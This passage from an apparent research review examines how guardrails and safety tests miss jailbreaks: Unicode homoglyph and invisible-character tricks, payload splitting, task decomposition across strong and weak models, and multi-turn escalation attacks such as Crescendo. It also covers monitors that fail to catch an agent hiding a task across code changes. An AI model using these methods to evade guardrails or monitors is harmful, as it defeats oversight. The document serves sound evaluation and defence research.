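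Deleting every invisible character would stop these insertions, but many of these characters have legitimate uses. The emoji for a woman cook is a woman and a frying pan joined by a zero-width joiner, and deleting the joiner leaves two separate emoji. The Scottish flag emoji is a black flag followed by tag characters. Joiners also control the shapes of letters in several Indian scripts, so Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, recommends that filters look for the patterns attackers use instead of removing all zero-width characters.

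Boucher and colleagues tried a more general fix. They converted the text to an image and read it back with character-recognition software. On a translation system, this stopped all their attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or backspaces, and most that used homoglyphs. But the software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the system's normal translation score by 6.2%.

### Why the guardrail and the model need a joint test

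Suppose the bakery's model would give the lemon cake recipe to anyone, and only the filter in front of it prevents this. A suite that tests the model alone gets the recipe with either spelling, so the Cyrillic о seems to make no difference. Testing the filter alone shows that the Cyrillic version gets through, but not whether the model can read it. Testing the whole system with only the ordinary spelling fails to get the recipe because the filter blocks the request. A suite finds the attack only if it sends the altered message through the filter to the model.

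For the attack to work, the guardrail has to miss the request and the model has to understand and answer it:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{guardrail misses}) \times P(\text{model gives harmful output} \mid \text{guardrail misses})$$

If 70% of the altered requests get past the guardrail and the model answers 10% of those, the attack success rate (ASR) is 7%. The share that the model answers can be very small. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B refused almost everything written in look-alike letters.

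Length limits can also cause a guardrail and a model to read different text, because altered text takes up more tokens. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text that read only the first 512 tokens. That limit cut off the end of 5.2% of the clean texts, 87.3% of those with homoglyphs and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces. A guardrail with the same limit could miss the end of a message that the model reads in full.

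The characters also have to reach the system intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that homoglyphs and invisible characters survived delivery as text messages and looked normal on Android phones and iPhones. Gao and colleagues say that variation selectors survive copying and pasting, but the copy-and-paste step in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* removed every inserted invisible character. A test that sends text directly to a model's API may therefore give a different result from one that uses the chat window.

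### Character tricks against six guardrails

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on guardrails. The researchers tested Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield and five guardrails with downloadable models. They used 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a model follow instructions it shouldn't. A program rewrote each prompt in 12 ways, including homoglyphs, full-width letters, zero-width characters, tags, reversed text and digits in place of letters.

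The table compares the share of unaltered prompts that each guardrail missed with the average share it missed across the 12 rewrites. Two guardrails were included in only one half of the test.

| Guardrail | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
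| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | – | – |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | – | 13% | 73% |

Hackett and colleagues report attack success rates for the altered prompts and put the unaltered figures in an appendix, but comparing the two changes how the results should be read. Protect AI v1 missed most injections even when no characters were altered, so its 77% is little evidence about the effect of Unicode. Meta's guardrail missed almost nothing before the prompts were altered and 70% afterward, which is strong evidence that the alterations caused the failures. The comparison for injections is slightly uneven, since the unaltered percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650, the size of the set before Hackett and colleagues filtered it to 476.

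Evasion rates also differed widely between techniques. Hiding text in the variation selectors after an emoji got past every guardrail every time. Tag characters got 90% of injections and 82% of jailbreaks through, while homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters averaged between 44% and 76%. NFKC would have turned the full-width prompts back into plain text, so at least some of these guardrails evidently didn't apply it. Randomly deleting letters had little effect, as 27% of those injections got through, compared with an average of 24% for unaltered ones.

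These rates cover only the first factor in the formula, because Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful when the guardrail labels the prompt harmless, regardless of how the model would respond. They checked that altered prompts still worked but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement. They reported the weaknesses to the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, so current versions of the guardrails may do better.

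### Whether recent models can read invisible text

Graves measured part of the second factor with harmless trivia questions. Each question contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, written either in tag characters or in binary, with two zero-width characters as the digits. The test covered five models and 8,308 replies. In some runs the model had a tool for running Python code, and some runs included a hint that hidden text was present or an explanation of how to decode it. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, across all the hint levels.

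| Model | Without the Python tool | With the Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to decode the characters, so a suite that tests a model without the tools it has in deployment would miss most of this behaviour. The hints mattered just as much. Without them, the models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time with no tool and 11% with one. An attacker who can only plant invisible text in a web page usually can't supply the decoding instructions, so Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what the models can decode, not of how vulnerable they are to attack.

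The models also differed in which characters they could use. Given the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and between 48% and 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suggests that their tokenisers handle the characters differently, but didn't test this. A suite with only one kind of invisible text could rank either model higher, depending on which kind it used.

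Hackett and colleagues placed their guardrails in front of GPT-4o-mini. In Graves' test, that model followed instructions written in tag characters 0.1% of the time, even though most runs included a hint. The tests used different prompts, but together they suggest that many tag-encoded attacks that got past the guardrails would have failed against the model.

Invisible characters can also get a model with no guardrail to answer harmful questions, without hiding the request. Gao and colleagues added hundreds of invisible variation selectors to the end of 50 harmful questions, leaving the visible words unchanged, and tested four open models from 2023 and 2024. Without the selectors, three models answered none of the questions and the fourth, Mistral 7B, answered 12%. The models answered between 0% and 28% when the selectors were chosen at random, and between 80% and 100% when they were found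 by a long automated search.

The search requires the probabilities the model assigns to particular opening words, which many commercial services don't provide. It also ran for up to 10,000 steps in each of five rounds, so a suite that adds a few random invisible characters to its prompts would show little of the weakness. Deleting the selectors before the text reaches the model would turn each prompt back into the plain question, but would also change how some emoji look.

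## One request split across several messages

In payload splitting, an attacker divides a request into parts that look harmless on their own and leaves the model to put them together. The parts can be sent in one message or across several, and a single-turn suite can test only the single-message version.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a harmless request, "write an academic paper". The user gives the model a word mapping in which "build" means "write", "interesting" means "academic" and "birdhouse" means "paper", so the request becomes "build an interesting birdhouse". This is the word-substitution cipher that Handa and colleagues tested, including its priming sentence, here an instruction to begin with "Step 1: Choose a topic".

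In the joined version, one message contains the mapping, the encoded request and the decoding instructions. In the split version, the first message introduces a mapping, the second contains only the heading "Mappings:", the next three give one pair of words each, and the sixth contains the encoded request and the decoding instructions. If the sixth message were sent alone in a new conversation, the model would not have the mapping and could at most give advice on carpentry, the literal subject of the encoded request.

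When a request is split across several messages, the target model replies after each one. In a 12-message transcript with nine word pairs, Claude 3 Opus first pointed out that the mapping was missing, then accepted each pair and repeated the growing list. By the last message, its context held a series of its own cooperative replies, which are absent when the same text is sent as a single message. Comparing the two versions therefore can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of those replies, even though the user's words are the same.

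### The same words in one message and in several

Most multi-turn attacks have no single-message equivalent. If an attacker escalates gradually and picks each message after reading the last reply, there is no fixed text to send all at once. Gibbs and colleagues wanted to test the same request both as a single message and split across several, so that only the form differed. They used a cipher because requests without one almost never succeeded in their early trials, which would have left too few successes to compare.

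They generated 4,136 harmful prompts from the AdvBench requests and tested 382 cases on eight 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They sent each case to a model once as a single message and once split across several. They labelled the replies by hand, counting any apparent attempt to answer as a success and leaving out ambiguous replies. The average attack success rate was 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for split ones. On 382 cases, that gap amounts to only about 12 successes.

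Individual models differed more. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only when joined. Of those on GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only when joined and none worked only when split.

Gibbs and colleagues don't give the counts behind these percentages, but the counts must be small, because there were only about 48 cases per model on average and most of those failed. The smallest counts that fit the Opus percentages are five and one out of 12, and GPT-3.5's third could be one attack out of three. If Opus did have 12 successful attacks, only six of them worked in one format but not the other. Six tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. If the counts were doubled, the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to two would be about 4%.

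As with encodings, some attacks failed because the model didn't understand the prompt. Splitting the prompt lowered comprehension on six of the eight models. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the joined prompts and 16.7% of the split ones, compared with 93.5% and 87.1% for Opus. Among the prompts that models understood, the average ASR was 28.7% for joined prompts and 36.1% for split ones. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that split attacks may be harder to defend against once a model can follow them.

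This inference is a little weaker because their measure of comprehension counted every refusal as a sign that the model had understood. If a model refused a joined prompt just because it looked like a cipher, the refusal would be counted as a failed attack that the model had understood, which would lower the figure for joined prompts.

Most of the difference between joined and split prompts also came from those that told the model to reply in a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When models understood these prompts, the ASR was 38.6% joined and 54.1% split. For prompts that allowed a normal reply, it was 22.9% joined and 26.7% split.

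### How equal averages can hide different failures

Suppose a tester sends the bakery's assistant 100 requests for different secret recipes, first with each request in a single message and then with each split across several. If 20 succeed each way, the ASR is 20% both times, regardless of which requests succeed. If the same 20 succeed both times, splitting the requests exposes no new recipes. If there is no overlap, 40 recipes are exposed and a single-turn suite misses half of them.

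Let *a* be the number of requests that succeed both ways, *b* the number that succeed only when split, and *c* the number that succeed only when joined, out of *N* requests. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{split}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{joined}}=\frac{b-c}{N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{asymmetry}=\frac{b+c}{a+b+c}$$

The difference in ASR is zero whenever *b* equals *c*, even if both are large. The second quantity, which Gibbs and colleagues call the prompting structure asymmetry, still measures the disagreement. It was 50% for Opus.

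But a high asymmetry doesn't prove that the format matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Suppose every request succeeds half the time in each format. If the tester sends each request once in each format, about a quarter will succeed in both, half in only one, and a quarter in neither. Of the requests that succeed at all, two-thirds will have succeeded in only one format, so chance alone produces an asymmetry of 67%.

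Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once. They acknowledge that random variation could affect the size of the asymmetry, but think it unlikely to explain all of it, since several models leaned clearly one way. That lean is the better evidence, because chance alone should make *b* and *c* about equal. It would have helped to send the joined version twice, as a simple control, and count how often the two runs disagreed.

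### Guardrails with and without the conversation

In principle, a guardrail should catch a split request if it reads the whole conversation but miss it if it checks each message separately. Gibbs and colleagues tested both approaches with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, and with a simpler guardrail of their own. They ran each guardrail on GPT-3.5 and then on GPT-4. The last two columns show false alarms on harmless requests that used the same cipher and splitting. Some of these requests, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse, contained alarming words.

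| Guardrail | Joined attacks missed | Split attacks missed, message alone | Split attacks missed, with conversation | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests with alarming words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo on GPT-3.5 | 50% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo on GPT-4 | 51.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Own guardrail on GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Own guardrail on GPT-4 | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

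On GPT-3.5, both guardrails missed more attacks when they were given the conversation. On GPT-4, they missed none with or without it, so those results can't show whether the conversation helped. NeMo on GPT-4 also blocked nearly all the harmless requests, so its blocking every attack is weak evidence that it could tell the two apart. Its instructions included blocking "garbled language", and GPT-4 may have classed anything written in a cipher that way.

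Splitting usually made the attacks easier to catch. This is probably partly because the scoring rule counts the whole attack as blocked if the guardrail flags any one message. An attack spread over 12 messages gives the guardrail 12 chances. Even a guardrail that flagged 10% of messages at random would stop 72% of such attacks. Splitting also puts each word pair in its own message, so an alarming word stands out.

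Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the guardrails responded to harmful-seeming words rather than to the meaning of the request, and the false alarms in the last column fit that explanation. If so, the 0% figures may not hold when a request is split into messages with no alarming words, such as a customer's questions about flour, then butter, then the oven.

### Safety that carries over between equivalent inputs

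*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, proposes a general standard for this kind of failure. It pairs inputs that have the same meaning and are equally harmful, such as a request and its translation, a text and an image of that text, or a single message and the same message split into several. A model meets the standard for one type of pair if, for every pair of that type, a safe reply to one input guarantees a safe reply to the other.

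The idea is narrower than mismatched generalisation because it leaves out attacks that change what the user is asking for. For practical research, Broomfield and colleagues narrow it further to attacks that people can explain and that work on several models and many different requests. They expect this smaller problem to be easier to solve.

The standard measures only consistency. A model that refused everything would meet it, and so would one that answered every harmful request in every format, because neither would give a safe reply in one format and an unsafe reply in another.

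Broomfield and colleagues repeat the averages of 21.0% and 24.1% from the earlier paper, so they don't confirm those figures independently. Their larger prompt set has 4,136 harmful requests. Each appears in joined and split form, with instructions to reply in a Caesar cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil, which makes six versions of each request and 24,816 prompts. The table gives the ASR over three runs on five models, with the joined figure before the split one.

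| Model | Caesar cipher | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% / 27% | 61% / 30% | 32% / 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% / 40% | 84% / 72% | 33% / 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% / 21% | 11% / 8% | 36% / 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% / 43% | 48% / 14% | 12% / 8% |
| GPT-4 | 42% / 48% | 58% / 4% | 19% / 3% |

Splitting raised the ASR in only four of the 15 comparisons. One of the four was a three-point rise for Sonnet in Tamil, where each figure has a standard error of eight points. The largest change was a drop from 58% to 4% for GPT-4 in Welsh. An automated judge using the StrongREJECT scale scored both refusals and failures to decode as zero, so the drop could reflect either.

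The scoring was also lenient, because any score above zero counted as a success. GPT-3.5 had a 48% ASR on joined prompts with Caesar replies, although human labellers in the earlier experiment found that it understood only 25% of joined prompts. Unless the prompts had become much easier, some of those successes were probably replies to misunderstood requests.

The same researchers also split requests across images, writing a harmful phrase as pictures of text and sending the pieces as either one image or several. Averaged over six models, the ASR was 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several. Here too, whether splitting raised or lowered the ASR depended on the model. With plain white backgrounds, it raised the ASR from 0% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lowered it from 72% to 30% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

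### A guardrail that rewrites the request

If models refuse a plain request more reliably than an unusual version of it, a guardrail can convert the unusual version first. Broomfield and colleagues built one that works in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the user's input as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The target receives the plain version. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal.
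3. If the target doesn't refuse, it receives the original input and answers that.

The first step should turn the whole birdhouse prompt into "write an academic paper". The third step returns to the original prompt, so a clumsy rewrite doesn't spoil the answer to a harmless request. The method is slower and more expensive because a harmless message needs a rewrite, a trial answer, a check for refusal and a second answer.

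They tested the guardrail with GPT-4o as both rewriter and target, using the two kinds of multi-image attack that had worked best on it.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

The two guardrails stopped about the same share of attacks, but NeMo refused far more harmless requests. But the rewriting guardrail can't do better than the target's own safety training. If GPT-4o would answer the plain English version, as it did for about 10% of the harmful requests in the text baseline, the guardrail lets the original through.

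These results cover requests split across images that arrive together. Broomfield and colleagues did not test the guardrail on requests split over several messages, and they describe it as having no awareness of the conversation. Given only the last of the six birdhouse messages, it would rewrite an innocent request about a birdhouse, because it would need the earlier messages to recover the real request.

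### Reading the whole conversation

An attacker can achieve a harmful goal by asking for a series of ordinary-looking tasks. Unlike a word mapping, this method doesn't require a key that others could find in the conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this a decomposition attack in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They tested whether guardrails, which they call monitors, could spot it while an AI agent carried out the tasks.

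They used 582 harmful goals, which Chen and colleagues had divided into sub-requests in 2025, and 583 harmless sets of tasks for comparison. The harmful goals had three to 13 parts, with a median of seven. A Gemma 4 model played the agent and also simulated the output of its tools.

One monitor read only the agent's latest message, while another read the whole conversation so far. With each allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, the first caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%. The first monitor did surprisingly well without seeing the request. A likely reason is that it judged the agent's actions, which can reveal a goal that the user's messages conceal.

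Timing was much worse. A flag is most useful after the agent's first harmful step but before it achieves the goal, since an email, for example, can't be recalled once it has been sent. The whole-conversation monitor raised its first flag in that period in only 17% of the harmful conversations, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

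The monitors also raised false alarms. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most of the models tested. Scoring only whether a monitor ever raised a flag would hide both problems.

One model wrote all the conversations in this test, and none of the attackers tried to evade the monitor, so the 96% is better read as the monitor's success rate against careless users. Pramod and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that placing unrelated harmless requests between the harmful parts makes the goal harder to recognise.

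### When no conversation holds the whole request

A rival baker could ask the assistant about flour on Monday and butter on Tuesday, each time in a new chat, then ask a different company's chatbot about the oven. A guardrail that checks one conversation at a time could not reconstruct the full request, because each conversation contains only part of it.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies requests split between two models. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model with good safety training will do the first part, and a weak model with poor safety training will do the second. In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then added the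 flaw.

Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43% of 300 such tasks, as judged by GPT-4. Alone, Opus succeeded on none and Llama on 2%. Jones and colleagues also had each model do both parts by itself to check whether dividing the task was enough, but Opus stayed at 0% and Llama reached only 3%.

The gain depended on the weak model. Llama 2 13B never succeeded more than 4% of the time with any partner, presumably because it couldn't edit the code well enough. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, whereas Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. When people couldn't see how to divide a task, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose related harmless tasks, sent those to the strong model, and gave the weak model the solutions as examples.

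All these models are now old, but testers still face the same problem. The strong model never gives a harmful reply, so even a perfect judge would give it an ASR of 0%. A test at release can't rule out this kind of misuse either, because a weak model released later may work better in combination with the strong one than any available at the time.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a strong model adds to what an attacker could do with a weak one. They call this uplift and define it for a set of tasks *T* as

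$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where the first term is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and the second is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do the tasks, there is no room for uplift. They started with 4,800 generated questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, that less restricted strong models agreed on, and that weak models usually got wrong. That left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

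The attacker's weak model, Qwen2.5 7B, split each biology question into harmless-looking sub-questions, sent them to the strong model as independent queries, and combined the answers. Every attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table compares the best of three single-turn jailbreaks with a version of the splitting attack in which the weak model had extra training in writing sub-questions.

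| Strong model | Asked directly | Best single-turn jailbreak | Split into separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5, the model that best resisted the other attacks. Without the extra training, it still reached 45.3% on GPT-5, which responded to only 48.3% of the harmless-looking pieces. On models that readily answered direct questions, splitting added little or did worse than a jailbreak.

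The uplift is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6% suggests. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused. The right baseline is the score of the weak model, which did not refuse and scored close to chance. With only 50 questions, a rate near 50% also has a sampling error of about seven points. The answers counted as correct were those that three strong models agreed on.

Checking each query separately worked poorly against this attack. Brown and colleagues compared a small language model's internal representations of the prompts. Jailbreak prompts were close to questions that models refuse, whereas most of the split queries were close to harmless ones. Each piece looked more harmless when the question was split into more pieces.

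Pramod and colleagues argue for stateful defences, which keep a record of each user's queries and the replies across chats and block the user once there is enough evidence. They report promising early results, but a longer record may not be enough by itself. Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), whom they cite, studied an agent that spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up over time caught it.

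A stateful defence also depends on recognising the user. An attacker can rotate between accounts, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, or divide the queries between two companies that don't share records. In both studies the weak model combines the pieces, and it can run on the attacker's computer, where no provider's guardrail can check the result.

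## Conversations that escalate or adapt to refusals

Gibbs and colleagues could compare joined and split requests because they wrote every message in advance. People using a chatbot usually read each reply before writing the next message, reword whatever the model refused, and start over when a conversation goes badly. Several automated attacks now do the same. These attacks need no cipher or word list, because each message can be an ordinary question.

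### Advance, retry, restart or stop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, describe multi-turn attacks as a loop. At turn *t*, the attacker sends a message $q_t$. The target *f* gives a reply $r_t$ that depends on the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$. A judge *J* scores the reply against the harmful behaviour *y*, and a control rule *C* uses the score to pick the next action:

$$r_t=f(q_t\mid H_{t-1}),\qquad e_t=J(r_t,y),\qquad a_t=C(H_t,e_t)$$

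Here $H_t$ is the old history plus the new message and reply. The score $e_t$ can be a plain yes or no, a flag for refusals, or a grade. The action $a_t$ takes one of four values:

- advance to the next message
- retry the current message in different words
- restart from the first message or another earlier one
- stop, because the attack has succeeded or used up its budget

A single-turn suite runs this loop once, with an empty history, and then stops.

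Suppose a customer wants the bakery's secret lemon cake recipe. She advances in two steps, asking the assistant which cakes the town is known for and then what makes the second one on its list special. When she asks for quantities, the assistant refuses, so she deletes that question and retries by asking how the cake's texture differs from a sponge. She then advances towards quantities again.

Deleting the question also deletes the refusal. The assistant's next reply depends only on the history it receives, which now shows a friendly chat in which it never objected. A tester who saves only the finished conversation would also miss the failed attempts and underestimate how much work the attack took.

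The judge in this loop often both steers the attack and decides whether it succeeded. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the loop stops early and the false success counts toward the attack success rate (ASR).

### Planned messages and messages written in reply

In some attacks, the attacker writes every message before the conversation starts, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues call offline generation. In online generation, the attacker writes each message after reading the previous reply. The customer's question about "the second one on the list" has to be generated online, because she couldn't have known what the list would contain.

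A tester can send the same list of prewritten prompts to every model, but messages written in reply to one model may make no sense to another. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) gives this as the reason multi-turn datasets are hard to build, and proposes using its attack program as the benchmark instead.

Few attacks are purely offline, however, because most that start from a planned list of messages still change a message when the target refuses it.

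### How four attacks run the loop

The table follows Zhang, Wei and colleagues' breakdown of four well-known methods.

| Attack | Overall plan | Messages | When a message fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | One fixed pattern | Written after each reply | Deletes the message and rewrites it |
| Foot-in-the-Door | One fixed pattern | Listed in advance | Adds an intermediate step or asks the target to revise its last answer |
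| ActorBreaker | New plans for each goal | Listed in advance | Rewrites the message in response to the reply |
| X-Teaming | New plans for each goal | Written after each reply | Rewrites the message using feedback, guided by the judge's score |

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues developed at Microsoft, opens with a harmless question on a related topic and moves towards the goal in small steps. The messages mostly refer to what the target has just written, with phrases such as "the second concern", and make little or no direct reference to the goal. In the automated version, GPT-4 is given examples of successful attacks and writes the messages. When the target refuses, the program removes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's notes, marked as refused, so that GPT-4 can try something else.

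In a 1966 psychology study by Freedman and Fraser, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were much more likely to accept a large, ugly one later. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns this finding into an attack in which a helper model writes a list of requests, each slightly more harmful than the one before. If the target refuses one, the program checks whether the target's last answer before the refusal fully met its request. If it did, the helper writes a new request that falls between the accepted one and the refused one. If the answer was too cautious, the program points out the mismatch and asks the target to revise the answer to match the request.

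ActorBreaker and X-Teaming put more effort into planning, using a model to devise several routes to each goal instead of following one pattern. X-Teaming divides the work among several model agents that plan the conversation, carry it out and improve it. If one plan fails, another may succeed, so the number of plans an attacker is allowed to try is an important part of the attack budget.

### Why earlier turns make a refusal less likely

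Researchers offer two main explanations for why these attacks work. One is that a model tends to continue patterns in its context, especially in text it wrote itself, so each cooperative answer makes the next one more likely. The other is that no single message states the attacker's aim, so a model or guardrail that mainly checks the latest message has little to flag.

Russinovich and colleagues tested both ideas on Llama 2 70B with a mild goal, getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first of their three messages asks for a short history of swearing in English, the second for a history of one particular word, and the third for a paragraph "using it". They left out some of the messages and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure", which usually leads to an answer, rather than "I", which usually leads to a refusal.

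| Earlier messages | Last message | Chance of a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing | History of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, then of the word | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| History of swearing, then of the word | Paragraph that names the word | Under 1% |

The third and fourth rows end with the same message, so the difference between 17.3% and 99.9% comes from the earlier conversation. The last two rows differ only in whether the final message names the word, and naming it cut the chance of compliance from almost 100% to almost zero. The attack therefore needed both the conversation history and the vague wording.

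In a follow-up, Russinovich and colleagues cut the model's answer to the second message down to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as the answer grew, except where a sentence reminded the model that the word was controversial. The chance still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect seems to come from related text building up rather than from any single sentence.

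This is good evidence for one old model and one mild request. It doesn't show that the model must have written the earlier text itself, because Russinovich and colleagues didn't test the same sentences in the user's message. Also, the first word of a reply doesn't always predict the rest.

The evidence for Foot-in-the-Door's explanation is less direct. Weng and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-4o families. The attack succeeded on an average of 94% of the JailbreakBench behaviours and 91% of 80 HarmBench behaviours, compared with 75% and 61% for the best single-turn attack tested. But it had three attempts at each behaviour and used 16 queries on average, while the other attacks ran on their default settings. The comparison shows that the attack as a whole works well, but it can't show that small commitments lower a model's resistance as they do a person's.

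Using several turns did not guarantee a higher score in that comparison. The two other multi-turn attacks averaged 28% and 59% on JailbreakBench, both below the best single-turn attack.

The most relevant evidence on ActorBreaker and X-Teaming concerns their components. Zhang, Wei and colleagues held budgets and judges equal and found that how an attack generates its messages explained most of the differences in attack success rate (ASR). This finding doesn't explain why some messages work better than others.

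### How far ahead Crescendo was

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven chat systems or models, with up to four attempts at each combination. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although in two of them a separate filter in Google's Gemini service caught the output.

They then compared the automated version with four other attacks on 50 AdvBench tasks. They gave most of the attacks, including Crescendo, ten independent attempts at each task. In the table, the first figure is the average ASR per attempt and the second is the ASR per task. PAIR is single-turn, while Contextual Interaction Attack uses a series of questions planned in advance.

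| Target | Crescendo | PAIR | Contextual Interaction Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% / 98% | 40.0% / 76% | 35.6% / 82% |
| Gemini Pro | 82.6% / 100% | 33.0% / 80% | 42.4% / 92% |

On GPT-4, Crescendo's average ASR was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than that of the other methods. These gaps appear in the paper's summary as improvements of 29% to 61%, because each gap was divided by Crescendo's own rate, which is an unusual way to express an improvement. On Gemini Pro, the gaps were 40 to 59 points, which appear in the summary as 49% to 71%.

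Extra attempts also narrowed Crescendo's lead over Contextual Interaction Attack on Gemini Pro, from 40 points when measured per attempt to eight points when each method had ten tries. A tester would therefore see much less difference between the methods when checking whether a model can be broken at all than when measuring how easily it can be broken.

GPT-4 both wrote Crescendo's messages and judged the replies. It sometimes judged that a reply had completed the task but did not label it a success because the content was harmful. Russinovich and colleagues added a second GPT-4 judge to catch such contradictions and checked the highest-scoring replies by hand. The same process judged every attack in the comparison, so judging errors affect the absolute success rates more than the ranking.

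### Human red-teamers against four defences

The best-known evidence that single-turn suites miss something important comes from Li and colleagues, who set experienced human red-teamers against models with strong published defences. They used 240 HarmBench behaviours and four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B Instruct:

- RR (representation rerouting) changes the model's internal activity so that it breaks down into gibberish when it starts to produce harmful content.
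- LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model against deliberate disturbances to its internal activity.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse even when it is already partway through a harmful answer.
- CYGNET is a closed commercial model that uses "circuit breaking", the approach behind RR, to detect harmful content.

Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per behaviour and used a chat window, with no access to the model's internals. A second person tried if the first got only a partial answer, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. None saw the others' attempts.

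| Defence | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks pooled | Human red-teamers | Humans' lead over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |
| CYGNET | 0% (from its own paper) | – | 70.4% | – |

A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% needed more than one turn.

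The automated scores also ranked CYGNET as safer than RR, although people broke it more often. Li and colleagues took CYGNET's automated score of 0% from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt, so the size of the gap between its automated and human results is uncertain. Their count of 169 human successes out of 240 is conservative because it excludes 17 behaviours that people elicited only after the circuit breaker had tripped. The public chat window would have ended the conversation at that point, but the API allowed it to continue.

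Lenient grading is unlikely to explain the humans' lead. A human jailbreak counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o all approved it, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those that people had approved. An automated jailbreak needed approval only from GPT-4o and one human reviewer.

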